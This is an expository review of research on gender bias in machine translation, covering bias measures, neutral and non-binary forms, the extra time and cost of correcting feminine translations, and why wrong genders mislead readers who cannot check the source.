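To measure perceptions, Farkas and Németh surveyed 1,000 Hungarians, who rated a hundred of the occupations from very masculine to very feminine. Below, women's and men's occupations are those with a majority of women or men in the statistics, or those rated feminine or masculine in the survey.

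| Baseline | Wrong pronoun, all jobs | Wrong pronoun, women's jobs | Wrong pronoun, men's jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian census | 35% | 67% | 14% |
| US employment figures | 44% | 73% | 22% |
| Hungarian perceptions (100 jobs) | 20% | 50% | 4.5% |

Women fare worse in every row, but the size of the problem varies by a factor of two, partly because the lists of jobs differ. Even for the same hundred jobs in the survey, 30% of the pronouns are wrong when judged against the census and only 20% when judged against perceptions. Google Translate was therefore closer to Hungarians' perceptions of who does each job than to who actually does it. Perceptions and census figures differ, since only a fifth of the respondents said that they had judged by the actual numbers of men and women. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues found the same tendency in their six systems, although the difference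 was slight.

Survey respondents' perceptions are useful for finding out where a system's choices come from, but they are a poor standard of fairness. A system that matched them perfectly would score zero for bias while reproducing every stereotype in the survey.

Employment figures have a different weakness in that someone has to choose which country's to use. Farkas and Németh use both Hungarian and American figures because the training text could have come from either country. An English translation may also have readers in India or Nigeria, where the figures differ from both.

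The bias score depends on the formula as much as on the baseline. If a system always used "she" for the occupation that is 60% female, Farkas and Németh would give it a bias score of zero, because no single pronoun does better. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues use a measure called GRAPE, which subtracts the expected share of one gender from its share in the translations, then divides the result by the expected share. With employment figures as the baseline, the score is (1 − 0.6)/0.6, or 0.67, so feminine forms are two-thirds more common than expected. With equal shares as the baseline, it is (1 − 0.5)/0.5, or 1, so they are twice as common as expected.

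The Hungarian study measures how much worse a system does than the best possible result for a system that produces only one translation. GRAPE measures how far the translations as a whole depart from the expected gender representation. This is closer to measuring representational harm, because a man in that occupation is missing from the translations whether or not the software could have avoided it.

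For current systems, the choice of baseline affects how biased the translations of particular job titles appear more than it affects the overall result. Google Translate's French translations used masculine forms nearly twice as often as they would have if they had matched either equal shares or French employment figures. Most of the six systems made administrative secretaries masculine in more than 80% of cases, which no baseline based on the present workforce would justify, since over 90% of administrative secretaries in France are women.

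In *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Staliunaite, Cheng and Vlachos propose looking at the model's confidence instead. A good model should be confident when there is one correct translation and uncertain when the source is ambiguous. This avoids having to choose a workforce. But a system that shows only its most probable translation could score well on uncertainty even if readers never see the feminine form.

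### Neutral wording, new pronouns and languages with little data

All these baselines divide people into men and women. In the French and Greek tests, the systems left a person's gender unspecified in fewer than 15% of cases on average, and GRAPE excludes those cases.

Some people use neopronouns, which are newly created pronouns such as "xe". *What about "em"?* (Lauscher, Nozza and colleagues, 2023) tested three commercial translation systems between English and five other languages. When the source text contained gender-neutral pronouns, the translations often had errors of grammar or meaning and often lost the neutrality. *FairTranslate* (2025) found that language models still translated inclusive French forms less well than masculine and feminine ones.

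Results from English-language tests are more hopeful. Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Do They Understand Them?*, report that models including GPT-4o and Claude 4 had become notably better at using "they" but were still inconsistent with neopronouns. Those tests did not involve translation, though, and a model that uses "they" well in English can still fail to produce *iel*, which is much rarer in French than "they" is in English.

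Another way to avoid specifying gender is to rephrase with ordinary words. "Pensioners" would usually become the masculine *i pensionati* in Italian, but *le persone pensionate* ("pensioned people") does not indicate their gender. Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, using 1,500 sentences from the European Parliament for each of four target languages. Half of the sentences left gender open and half specified it. Five open models had to label each sentence as gendered or neutral and then translate it accordingly.

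The models were good at labelling but much worse at following their labels, and they often produced a gendered translation after writing "neutral". For many combinations of model and language, the translation matched a neutral label less often than it would have by chance. Results were worst for Italian and Greek. In the strongest model, the label had about as much influence on translations that came out gendered as on those that came out neutral. The difficulty therefore seems to be finding neutral wording, since the models could already identify when it was needed.

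Finding a gender-neutral wording isn't trivial for people either. When three professional translators neutralised the same sentences, all three chose the same wording in only 9% to 15% of cases, depending on the language. Because so many answers are acceptable, comparing each output with a single reference translation would mark good translations as wrong. GPT-4o judged the results instead, and it agreed with human annotators 92% of the time.

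Neutral wording and new pronouns also affect people differently. *Le persone pensionate* doesn't assume anyone's gender, but it doesn't make non-binary people visible the way *iel* does. Neutral wording is probably enough for a crowd of pensioners, but a person who has asked others to use *iel* may feel that a neutral paraphrase leaves out their gender.

In languages with little training text, a system can also look unbiased because of a mistake. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Hindi-English Machine Translation* (Gupta, Ramesh and Singh, 2021) tested Google Translate on Hindi pronouns, which do not indicate gender. For occupations, about 57% of the translations were masculine, 16% feminine and 27% neutral. For sentences with the polite pronoun *ve*, 87% of the translations contained "they", which gave the system an excellent score. But *ve* is also the ordinary word for several people, and Gupta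 and colleagues think this explains the result, as the system may have turned one respected person into a group. These figures are old, but any measure that rewards "they" can still count this error as gender-neutral translation.

More training text in a language can help in some respects. Latxa is a version of Meta's Llama model that researchers adapted to Basque. The larger of its two sizes produced Spanish translations that followed Basque employment patterns about twice as closely as the original Llama's did (0.41 against 0.22 on the scale above), but it still favoured masculine forms overall.

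Ghosh and Chatterjee think the harm extends beyond how individuals are portrayed. A translation that replaces neutral Bengali pronouns with "he" or "she" puts Bengali speakers into categories that their own pronouns do not impose. They connect this to the colonial history that made English so dominant. They also worry that faulty translations published on the web will become training data for later systems. This is plausible, but they do not measure how often it happens.

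### Whether such translations change what readers believe

Much of the concern about representational harm is about how translations affect readers, but the benchmark studies above examined only text. Savoldi and colleagues state that biased translations can damage people's self-esteem, make them feel that their identity is invalid, and reinforce the belief that only men are qualified for senior positions. They cite research from psychology and related fields for these claims, and present no translation experiments of their own.

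The most relevant experiments concern masculine generics, the masculine forms that writers use for mixed groups or for people whose gender they don't know. *Man Made Language Models?* (Doyen and Todirascu, 2026) summarises the psycholinguistic research as demonstrating that these forms lead readers to think of men. In a well-known example, *Generically Intended, but Specifically Interpreted* (Gygax, Gabriel and colleagues, 2008), participants read a sentence about a group of people with a certain job, then a sentence mentioning that some of the group were men, or that some were women. They then decided whether the second sentence was a sensible continuation of the first.

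French and German participants, who read grammatically masculine job titles, accepted the men more readily than the women, even for jobs that people associate with women. English job titles have no grammatical gender, and English readers instead followed the stereotype of each job. Stereotypes alone can't easily explain this difference, because all three groups read about the same jobs. This suggests that the masculine form itself affects whom readers picture.

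This makes it likely that a translation full of masculine job titles leads French or German readers to picture more men than the English original would. It doesn't show that their view of the profession is still different a week later, or that a girl who reads such translations becomes less interested in engineering. The experiment measured a quick judgement about a sentence, and people who picture men while reading may still know that many of the workers are women.

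It also does not apply equally to every language. The participants read masculine plurals, which French and German writers use for mixed groups. In modern English, "he is an engineer" refers only to a man. An English reader of a translation from Hungarian therefore takes the sentence to be about a particular man, and may be wrong about that person's gender even if the reader's view of engineers doesn't change.

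It is also unclear how much translation adds to readers' existing exposure to masculine generics. Doyen and Todirascu gave six language models general questions and instructions in French and found masculine generics in about 28% of the answers, and in 79% when the prompt contained one. Human writers of French use them too. Someone who reads mostly French already sees these forms often, so a few more in a translated article may make little difference. The effect could be larger where the source language leaves gender open and the reader relies heavily on translation, as a Basque speaker reading machine-translated Spanish might.

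An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving one group of readers ordinary machine translations for several weeks and another group the same texts with balanced or neutral forms. If the groups gave different estimates of how many engineers are women, or of how well women would do the job, the translations would be the likely cause. A difference in whom readers picture while reading a single sentence would not be enough to separate the possibilities.

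## Unequal service and the cost of correcting gender

Researchers can time how long it takes someone to correct a machine translation, though nobody has yet tracked what readers of these translations come to believe over time. Suppose a woman uses translation software to put her professional biography into Italian. The English begins "I am a researcher and was born in Turin", and the software returns "Sono un ricercatore e sono nato a Torino". She has to change three of the eight words to make the sentence describe a woman: "Sono una ricercatrice e sono nata a Torino". A man with the same biography can leave it as it is. She will have to make similar changes throughout the biography, even though they both pay the same price for the software.

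Machine translation causes a quality-of-service harm when it works worse for one group of users than for another. Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) set out to measure this harm in *What the Harm?*. They class the extra effort of correcting gender as an allocational harm because they regard translation software as a resource in its own right. They had little earlier work to build on. Of the 105 papers on gender in machine translation that they found in the main archive of language-technology research, only 24 involved people in assessing bias, and 18 of those had them judge the software's output. Five surveyed people whom the bias might affect.

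### Correcting the same sentences into two genders

The experiment had 88 participants, of whom 74 were professional translators and 14 were Italian high-school students with upper-intermediate English. They corrected sentences that Google Translate had translated from English. Six groups each worked on 250 sentences, four in Italian, one in Spanish and one in German. Most of the sentences came from Wikipedia biographies, usually ones where nothing in the English showed the person's gender, as in "Hatoyama worked as assistant professor". One Italian group had biographies that did state the gender. Each of these English sentences had a "she" version and a "he" version, which Google Translate translated separately. Another Italian group had sentences from TED talks in which speakers referred to themselves, such as "I immediately began to doubt myself".

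For every sentence, one person produced a feminine version and someone else a masculine one. Each participant made about 15 sentences feminine and another 15 masculine, so a slow or fussy participant added to both totals. Participants were told which gender to use and asked to fix only essential errors. None of them knew the purpose of the study.

An online editing program recorded the time spent on each sentence. The researchers also calculated an edit rate, which is the number of changes (words inserted, deleted or replaced, and phrases moved) divided by the number of words in the corrected text, times 100. The researcher from Turin has an edit rate of 3/8 × 100, or 37.5, and her male colleague has a rate of 0.

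Each row below covers 250 sentences for each gender, with times in hours and minutes.

| Group | Time, feminine | Time, masculine | Extra time | Edit rate, feminine | Edit rate, masculine | Sentences changed, feminine / masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, gender stated in the English | 2:58 | 2:11 | 36% | 8.17 | 5.16 | 142 / 83 |
| Italian, speakers on themselves | 2:33 | 1:27 | 76% | 8.07 | 3.16 | 226 / 58 |
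| Italian, ambiguous biographies | 2:38 | 0:57 | 178% | 16.51 | 5.47 | 243 / 70 |
| Spanish, ambiguous biographies | 2:13 | 1:13 | 81% | 14.88 | 5.76 | 242 / 93 |
| German, ambiguous biographies | 2:12 | 0:30 | 334% | 15.62 | 2.54 | 228 / 40 |
| Italian, ambiguous biographies, students | 2:08 | 0:29 | 330% | 13.18 | 1.79 | 242 / 38 |
| Average | 2:27 | 1:08 | 116% | 12.74 | 3.98 | 221 / 64 |

Savoldi and colleagues found that 250 sentences took an average of 2 hours 27 minutes to correct into the feminine and 1 hour 8 minutes to correct into the masculine. The feminine versions needed about three times as many edits. The differences were statistically significant in every group. In their introduction, they write that the feminine versions needed four times as many edits, but their averages don't support that figure. They also print the German masculine edit rate as 5.47, the same as the Italian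 one, but only 2.54 fits the average and percentage increase they give.

The feminine sentences took longer overall almost entirely because more of them needed editing. Participants changed 221 of the 250 feminine sentences and 64 of the masculine ones. An edited sentence took about 40 seconds in the feminine and 64 in the masculine, presumably because masculine sentences needed editing only when something other than gender was wrong.

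The extra time spent on the feminine ranges from 36%, where the English stated the gender, to about 330% among the students and among the professionals who worked into German. The students and the professionals who corrected the same Italian sentences both spent about 100 extra minutes on the feminine. Savoldi and colleagues write that the gap widens with students, but it widens only as a percentage, because the students spent so little time on the masculine. For example, Google Translate had rendered "overseeing" with the clumsy *supervisionando*, which professionals replaced in both versions, while students left it and fixed only the gender. The students' results isolate the gender corrections well, but they don't show that inexperienced people lose more time.

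The average gap of 79 minutes works out at 19 seconds a sentence, or about six minutes for a biography of 20 sentences. That is a nuisance for someone correcting one biography, but a greater burden for someone who applies for jobs abroad every week or corrects translations for a living.

### Whether someone has to do the extra work

When the source doesn't indicate a person's gender and the software offers only one translation, some users will have to correct it. If Google Translate had made all the ambiguous biographies feminine, men would have faced roughly the work that women faced in the experiment. A developer could defend the masculine default as efficient if most users were men. Suppose, for illustration, that 70 of every 100 people who translate such biographies are men. A masculine default would leave 30 people with corrections to make, a random choice would leave 50 on average,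 and a feminine default would leave 70.

The problem with this defence is that the same people do the correcting every time. Choosing the gender at random would create more work in total but share it evenly between women and men, and a timing experiment can't determine whether the total amount of work or its even distribution matters more.

The defence fails where the English states the gender, as in "She was appointed Archdeacon of Lismore", because there is nothing to guess. Participants still changed 142 of the feminine translations in that group, compared with 83 of the masculine ones. If both sets had about the same number of other errors, roughly 59 sentences, nearly a quarter of the sample, needed a change only because the person was a woman. This group is the clearest case of bias, although its 36% increase is the smallest in the table.

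### Who pays for the corrections

If the woman hires a translator to correct the Italian, she may have to pay for the extra work. Savoldi and colleagues estimated the cost from the edit rates of three groups of professionals who worked into Italian, which averaged 10.92 for the feminine and 4.60 for the masculine. They assumed a full translation price of €0.09 per English word and applied a published scale of discounts for correcting machine output. On that scale, a translator earns 35% of the full price, or €0.0315 a word, when the edit rate is above 0 and no higher than 10, and 40%, or €0.036, when it is between 10 and 20. For 5,629 words, the average length of the three samples, the feminine version costs €202.63 and the masculine version €177.30.

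The difference of about €25, or 14%, exists only because the feminine version's edit rate, 10.92, is slightly above the threshold of 10. At a rate of 9.9, both versions would have cost €177.30, although the feminine one would still have needed more than twice as many edits. The result also depends on averaging the three samples. If a translator billed them separately, only the ambiguous biographies, with a rate of 16.51, would cross the threshold. These are the shortest texts, at about 4,250 words, so the feminine versions of all three samples would cost about €19 more in total, compared with €76 at the averaged rate.

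Thresholds can exaggerate the gap as well as hide it. On the same scale, a text that needs no edits costs 30% of the full price, and one with an edit rate between 30 and 40 costs 90%. A biography made up entirely of sentences like the one about Turin would therefore cost the woman three times as much as her male colleague, though few real texts are so full of gendered words.

Other translators agree a fixed price per word before they start. The customer then pays €177.30 for either version, and the translator is not paid for the extra work. Savoldi and colleagues say that pricing by edit rate compensates the translator and moves the cost to the customer, but it seems to do so only in part. In the three Italian groups, the feminine versions took 78% longer, while the translator's pay in the example rises by 14%. Savoldi and colleagues also suggest that underpaid translators may make fewer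 corrections than a text needs, which would leave women with worse translations. They did not test this, and they calculated the prices rather than using real bills.

### What automatic scores miss

Developers mostly measure gender bias with software, which is much cheaper than recruiting 88 people. BLEU, a common score, counts how many words and short phrases in a translation also appear in a human reference translation. A developer can score a translation against a feminine and a masculine reference for the same sentence, and the difference shows which gender the system favours.

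Savoldi and colleagues compared these differences in BLEU, sentence by sentence, with the differences in human effort. The correlation was weak, at −0.19 for edit rate and −0.18 for time per word. (It is negative because better translations tend to have higher BLEU scores and need less editing.) Differences in BLEU therefore account for less than 4% of the variation in extra effort. COMET, a newer score that usually agrees better with human judgements of overall quality, did slightly worse, at −0.12 and −0.17. Within individual groups, the correlation between BLEU and edit rate ranged from −0.44 to 0.19, so even its sign varied. The two measures of human effort, edit rate and time, correlated with each other at 0.54.

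This may be partly because BLEU only captures gender in words that match a reference. Suppose the two references use *studioso* and *studiosa* ("scholar") for a researcher, and the software writes the masculine *ricercatore*. The word matches neither reference, so it adds nothing to the measured gap, but a woman still has to change it.

The scores are more useful than these correlations suggest. Over whole samples, the five groups of professionals rank in the same order by percentage gap in BLEU as by percentage gaps in time and edits, with the smallest gaps for the biographies that stated the gender and the largest for the German ones. Five groups are too few to rule out chance, but a developer could probably use BLEU to find where a system treats the two genders most unequally. BLEU is a poor guide to how much extra work the inequality causes. In German, the feminine score was 25% lower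 than the masculine one, but the feminine corrections took more than four times as long.

### How far the results carry

Savoldi and colleagues counted a sentence that a participant left unchanged as taking no time, although the participant had to read it to decide. The recorded times therefore omit more work for the masculine versions, where participants left about 186 of 250 sentences unchanged, than for the feminine versions, where they left about 30. If each of those sentences took ten seconds to read (again an invented figure), the average times would rise to 2 hours 32 minutes for the feminine versions and 1 hour 39 minutes for the masculine, and the extra time for the feminine would fall from 116% to 54%. The gap would still be 53 minutes, and the edit rates would not change.

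The gap is also unlikely to come from a few unusual translators. Two groups of professionals, volunteers from the European Commission's translation service and paid freelancers, corrected the same 125 Italian sentences. The volunteers spent 46 minutes longer on the feminine than on the masculine, and the freelancers spent 40 minutes longer.

Every sentence in the experiment contained at least one word whose gender the target language had to express. Biographies, CVs and many official forms also use such words often, but washing-machine manuals don't. Savoldi and colleagues argue that the bias would be the same in other texts but harder to detect. That may be true, but the time a user loses to correcting gender depends on how often the text refers to people.

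The study compared feminine with masculine texts, and the participants, most of them women, worked on both. A man who corrects his wife's CV does the same extra work that she would. The conclusion that women get worse service therefore assumes that women usually want feminine forms for themselves, which seems reasonable.

The experiment tested only Google Translate, and nobody seems to have repeated it with a general-purpose language model. Such models would probably show a gap too, since Murillo and colleagues and *ConGA* both found that recent ones still favour masculine forms. The gap might be smaller where the source states the gender, because Manna and colleagues found that training a model to follow instructions made it much better at using "she". A woman using a chatbot can also mention her gender before pasting in the biography, but only if she knows she needs to. People who correct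 translations in specialised programs have less help. *The past and future of Fairslator* (Měchura, 2026) notes that in most of these programs, users who change a person's gender still have to edit the words by hand.

Savoldi and colleagues left out non-binary forms because these are not standardised in Italian, Spanish or German, so participants would have needed extra time just to think about unfamiliar words. Lardelli (2025), in *Gender-fair language in translation and post-editing*, studied that kind of effort directly. Twelve language professionals produced German versions of three short English texts, either by translating them or by correcting machine translations. They reworded one text to avoid gender, as with *Lehrkraft* ("teaching person") for a teacher. In another they used forms with a special character, such as *Lehrer:in*, and in the third they used a system of newly invented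 forms. Correcting was generally faster than translating. With the invented forms, participants were more active on screen, felt they had made more effort and were less successful at using the forms. The study had only twelve participants and no masculine or feminine versions for comparison, so we can't use it to estimate how much extra effort a non-binary user has to make. Non-binary users who want invented forms probably have to make more effort than women do, because they have to learn or work out the forms as well as type them.

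Researchers can also look for unequal service by asking users whether a translation is good enough to rely on. For *OUVIA*, Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2026) recruited 174 English speakers, about half of them women, from three groups: white Americans, Black Americans and native speakers of Hindi. The speakers recorded short requests, such as booking a taxi or describing symptoms to a pharmacist, and one of four speech translation systems turned each recording into Portuguese. A Portuguese speaker answered questions about the translation, and a bilingual checker marked the answers. The English speakers then saw the results and rated the translation from 1 to 5 on satisfaction, trust and willingness to use it.

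Among the Hindi speakers, women gave ratings 0.2 points lower than men did, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. White American women, if anything, gave higher ratings than white American men. The difference between white American women and Hindi-speaking women was clearer, with estimated average ratings of 4.18 and 3.69. These results are weak evidence that speech translation serves women worse in general. They are also weak evidence about gendered words, because nobody corrected a translation and a low rating could just as well reflect a misheard accent.

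Effort is an incomplete measure because people only spend time on the errors they notice. The participants in the 2024 experiment knew which gender each person should have. Toledo-Báez and García-Serrano (2025), in *Sesgos invisibles*, describe a more ordinary task, in which professional translators corrected Spanish versions of news items from the European Medicines Agency. They were asked to produce text fit to publish and had no time limit. One item mentioned the agency's executive director, Emer Cooke, who is a woman, and the translation system DeepL had given her title in the masculine, as *director ejecutivo*. Toledo-Báez and García-Serrano report that 30% of participants left it that way. That 30% consists of three people, so it apparently refers to a group of about ten, not to all 29 usable participants. None of the three had formal training in correcting machine translations. The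 measures used in the 2024 experiment would record no time or edits for this error, but a reader of their Spanish would take the director for a man.

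## How a wrong gender misleads readers who cannot check the source

Spanish readers who see Emer Cooke called *director ejecutivo* in a machine-translated news item can take her for a man without misreading the text. The title is masculine, and when a news item uses it for one named person, that person is normally a man. To find the error, readers would need the English original or some knowledge of Cooke, and people who rely on machine translation often have neither.

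### What the writer, the reader and the person described can notice

To catch a wrong gender, someone has to see the gender in the translation and compare it with the source or the person described. A translation usually involves three people, and each tends to lack something needed for the comparison.

The writer knows the source text, and often the person it describes, but can't read the translation. Suppose an English speaker emails an Italian hotel to say "My colleague will arrive at six". The writer may know that the colleague is a woman without realizing that the software had to choose between *il mio collega* and *la mia collega*. English didn't require that choice, so the writer doesn't think to check it.

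A reader who can't read the source has to rely on the gender in the translation, so a hotel receptionist who reads "he" in a translated message expects a man. A reader can notice when the translation contradicts itself, such as when it uses masculine forms for a colleague called Francesca. Names help less when the languages are distant. Someone who needs software to read Turkish may not know that Ayşe is a woman's name, or that both men and women are called Deniz.

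The person described would recognise the error at once but may never see the translation. A doctor in a Turkish news story, for example, has little reason to read it in English.

One person can have two of these roles. A woman who machine-translates her own biography into Italian is both the writer and the person described, but if she can't read Italian, she will send it off without noticing the masculine forms. A woman who reads machine-translated instructions from a hospital is both the reader and the person described. She will notice that the Spanish *cansado* ("tired") is masculine, and may wonder whether the hospital gave her another patient's instructions.

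Even a bilingual reader can't always tell whether a translation has the wrong gender. One who compares the Turkish "O bir doktor" with "He is a doctor" can see that the software guessed, but only someone who knows the doctor can tell whether the guess was wrong.

### Why the error stays hidden

Translation researchers distinguish fluency, how well a text reads in the target language, from adequacy, how much of the source's meaning it preserves. A wrong gender usually damages only adequacy. For example, "He is a doctor" is correct English even if the doctor is a woman. Agreement makes the problem worse in Spanish, because a reader would notice the mismatch in *una buen amigo*, but a wrong gender looks grammatical when the software uses it consistently.

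Savoldi and colleagues warn that "deceptively fluent" output may keep readers from noticing errors. They cite a 2018 pilot study by Marianna Martindale and Marine Carpuat, in which clumsy wording reduced people's trust in a translation more than wrong meaning did. If readers judge translations by their fluency, they have less reason to suspect errors as the writing improves. Better writing doesn't necessarily remove gender errors, since recent models write very well and still favour masculine forms.

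The translated text also doesn't show where the software guessed a gender. A "he" translated from the Spanish *él* looks the same as a "he" guessed from the gender-neutral Turkish *o*. Some translation apps show a second version or a warning, but these are usually lost when someone pastes the text into an email.

A wrong gender is also harder to notice when it fits a stereotype, because readers have no reason to doubt it. AlgorithmWatch's *Female historians and male nurses do not exist* reports an older test of Google Translate on job titles whose gender was clear in the source. The German *die Präsidentin* (a female president) became the masculine *il presidente* in Italian, and *der Krankenpfleger* (a male nurse) became the feminine *l'infirmière* in French. Italian and French readers would probably find neither translation odd. *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (2025) found that most of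 the systems it tested on German sentences were still biased, even though the sentences clearly marked the person's gender. The language model in the test did better than the traditional systems.

Stereotypical errors are harder to notice, so the errors users report are probably a poor sample of those that systems make. For example, users are more likely to complain when the software turns a male plumber into a woman than when it turns a female plumber into a man.

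Whether readers notice a wrong gender depends largely on the words around it. If a translation reads "He is pregnant and will stop work in May", most readers will suspect the pronoun. If it reads "He has a new job and will start work in May", they won't, even when the source is about a woman. The first sentence may also be correct, because some trans men become pregnant, and a reader who changed the pronoun to "she" would misgender them.

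Pronouns that change halfway through a text can also reveal that the software guessed a person's gender. A system that translates each sentence separately may call the same person "he" in one line and "she" in the next. A system that uses one gender for that person throughout avoids this inconsistency, but if the gender is wrong, readers lose their best clue to the error. Readers also can't assume that the software has taken account of everything on the page. Manna and colleagues cite several studies in which translation models ignored relevant context or gave weight to irrelevant words.

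### One hundred doctors

Suppose 100 Turkish sentences each refer to a different doctor with the gender-neutral pronoun *o*, and 40 of the doctors are women (the numbers are invented). If the software translates every *o* as "he", 40 of the translations are wrong, and a reader who sees only the English can't tell which ones.

When someone writes "he" about a doctor in English, it is strong evidence that the doctor is a man, because people rarely use "he" for a woman. In these translations it is no evidence at all, since the software would have written "he" either way. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, makes the difference exact:

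$$\frac{P(\text{man} \mid \text{he})}{P(\text{woman} \mid \text{he})} = \frac{P(\text{man})}{P(\text{woman})} \times \frac{P(\text{he} \mid \text{man})}{P(\text{he} \mid \text{woman})} = \frac{0.6}{0.4} \times \frac{1}{1} = 1.5$$

Reading the translation does not change the odds that a doctor is a man, which remain 1.5 to 1. A reader who understood the system would therefore be 60% confident that any one of these doctors was a man.

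Most readers will treat the translated sentence as ordinary English. If English writers use "he" for 99 in 100 men and one in 100 women, these readers will assume that "he" is 99 times as likely to be used for a man as for a woman, when the translation is equally likely to use it for either. A reader who assumes this is more than 99% confident that each doctor is a man, and so expects to be wrong about fewer than one of the 100 doctors but is wrong about 40.

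Choosing pronouns at random would not solve this problem. If the software used "he" for a random 60% of the sentences, it would on average get 36 of the men and 16 of the women right, making 48 errors instead of 40. The proportion of women in the translations would be accurate, which might improve the overall portrayal of doctors. But a reader who wanted to know one particular doctor's gender would learn no more than before and would be misled slightly more often.

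Suppose software translates 100 sentences, 60 about men and 40 about women. Half of the sentences about women contain a clue, such as a pregnancy, and the software writes "she" for those and "he" for the rest. All 20 uses of "she" are right, but only 60 of the 80 uses of "he" are, or 75%. Readers can therefore trust "she" more than "he" when the default is masculine. The reverse may be true for nurses, and few readers could know which default applies to a given job and language pair.

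People meet such translated sentences one at a time, in different emails and articles, and each sentence is believable by itself. Someone who saw all 100 original translations together might well notice the lack of women.

### Londa Schiebinger's interview

Schiebinger noticed the errors in the translation of her own interview because she was reading about herself. Spanish newspapers had interviewed her in Madrid, and when she later put the text through Google Translate, she "got a shock" because it repeatedly called her "he" (Schiebinger 2014, *Nature*).

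An article reproduced in *Llengües i llengua* identifies some of the words that led translation software to refer to Schiebinger as a man. She had run an *El País* piece about her work through Google Translate and a rival, Systran. Both translated *dice* as "he said" and *suyo* as "his". *Dice* means "says", and Spanish usually omits the subject pronoun when the subject is clear. English needs a subject, so the software had to add one. *Suyo* can mean "his" or "hers", depending on the owner. Neither word indicates that Schiebinger is a woman, but the rest of the piece does.

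The translation also contained mistakes that any English reader would notice. In Mètode's *Interview with Londa Schiebinger*, Schiebinger remembered an occasional "it wrote", and Arantes (2019) gives another example, "it thought", in *Gender and sex analysis opens up new horizons for research and innovation*. The same reader would have no reason to question "he said", and might even take it as a sign that "it" should be "he".

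In the summer of 2012, Schiebinger invited Google and several language-processing experts to a workshop at Harvard. They listened for about 20 minutes, she writes, and then said, "We can fix that!" She told Mètode that Google's people had not known about the problem. If so, Google, which had an enormous number of users, learned about it from someone its software had misdescribed.

Schiebinger attributed the errors to the greater frequency of "he" on the web. She also pointed out that the ratio of masculine to feminine pronouns in American books had fallen from a peak of 4:1 in the 1960s to about 2:1. That change would not have corrected the translations, since a system that always picks the more common pronoun picks "he" at either ratio.

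These accounts document the error and how someone found it, but none mentions a lost invitation or any other practical consequence for Schiebinger. It is easy to guess what an English reader without her knowledge would have concluded, but nobody recorded such a case.

### Whether people notice errors, and how far they trust the text

Several experiments have tested whether people can recognise a bad translation from or into a language they don't know. The three below show how people behave when they can't check the translation, though none of them concerned gender.

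*Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington, D.C. The visitors had to help a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps and find a lost item. They saw four of her messages in Spanish, each with an English translation. For each message, they judged the translation, chose which of two pictures matched it and rated their confidence. They then learned whether they had chosen correctly.

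The first and last translations were accurate. The middle two contained errors, and each visitor saw only one kind: clumsy English, a wrong meaning that did not affect the choice of picture, or a wrong meaning that did. In one message, the Spanish speaker described stepping on letters and signs in many languages. The translation, "Write letters and signs of many languages", led people away from a picture of a decorated floor and towards one of sticky notes on a wall.

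Visitors who knew Spanish well noticed every kind of error. Those who knew some Spanish noticed clumsy English but not wrong meanings, and those who knew none did not reliably notice even clumsy English. When the wrong meaning affected the choice of picture, visitors with little or no Spanish chose the wrong picture more often than they did with accurate translations.

Only 63 visitors knew no Spanish, so about 21 of them saw each kind of error. Their failure to notice clumsy English may partly reflect these small numbers. The result for the 353 people with some Spanish is more reliable. It suggests that a little knowledge of the source language helps people spot awkward sentences, but not fluent sentences with the wrong meaning.

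People who knew less Spanish were less confident, but errors did not significantly lower anyone's confidence. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people without good Spanish relied on bad translations because they didn't know what else to do, not because they were sure the translations were right. Just telling people that machine translation makes mistakes may therefore achieve little.

Afterwards, visitors rated their willingness to use the system again on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.00 for those who had seen wrong meanings without consequences, 2.90 for those misled by wrong meanings and 2.81 for those who had seen clumsy English. The differences are small, but they suggest that people trust a system less when they can see its errors or when the errors have consequences for them. The visitors learned during the experiment that a translation had misled them, but a person who reads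 a translation that wrongly makes a Turkish doctor a man usually gets no such correction.

The museum task had low stakes, which may have made people careless. But Xiao and colleagues point out that people who volunteer for a study in a museum may examine translations more closely than most users do.

For the writer's side of the problem, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, recruited 73 English speakers in the United States who knew little or no Spanish. The participants saw official COVID-19 guidance in English with a Spanish translation and decided whether it was safe to give to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. Of the 20 translations, ten were safe and ten needed a bilingual person to review them. Participants first decided without help. They then decided again with one of four aids:

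| Aid | Right decisions with the aid | Decisions changed from right to wrong | Trust in the aid (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable errors highlighted in the Spanish | 64.7% | 10.0% | 3.89 |
| A language model's written assessment | 69.3% | 13.3% | 4.11 |
| The Spanish translated back into English | 71.6% | 7.2% | 4.06 |
| Questions answered from both the English and the back-translation | 76.5% | 7.8% | 4.22 |

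Approving every translation would have scored 50%, so participants were far from reliable even with the best aid. In every group except the one given written assessments, they did significantly better on good translations than on bad ones. Participants abandoned right answers more often with written assessments than with any other aid, yet they rated them as helpful as the two more successful methods.

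Back-translation is also an unreliable guide to gender. If a woman translates "I am a researcher" into Italian and gets the masculine "Sono un ricercatore", the text will probably come back as "I am a researcher". The error disappears because the English sentence doesn't mark gender. Back-translation can also make a good Turkish translation look wrong, since "She is a doctor" may come back as "He is a doctor". The table of questions and answers depends on back-translation too, so it can fail in the same ways.

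Subject expertise doesn't replace knowledge of the language. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, asked 65 physicians who knew no Chinese to judge Google Translate's Chinese translations of 28 sentences from emergency-department discharge instructions. Bilingual physicians had judged 13 of the translations inadequate. The participants decided whether they would give each translation to a patient who read only Chinese. They judged all 28 without help, then again with either a back-translation or an automatic quality label.

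Once the researchers took confidence into account, the quality labels improved physicians' decisions overall, and back-translation did not. But back-translation was much better for catching dangerous errors. One sentence told a patient that surgeons had drained their knee, and its Chinese translation posed a high clinical risk. Of the physicians who saw a back-translation, 91% rightly withheld it, compared with 37% of those who saw the quality label. For a seizure diagnosis whose translation could have endangered the patient's life, the figures were 97% and 80%.

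The software gave false reassurance about two of the nine translations that carried a moderate or greater clinical risk, labelling them as consistent with the source. It belongs to the COMET family of scores, and another COMET score was a poor guide to the effort of correcting gender in the experiment with 88 participants. A quality score for a whole sentence may barely change when a gender error affects only the final vowel of an adjective.

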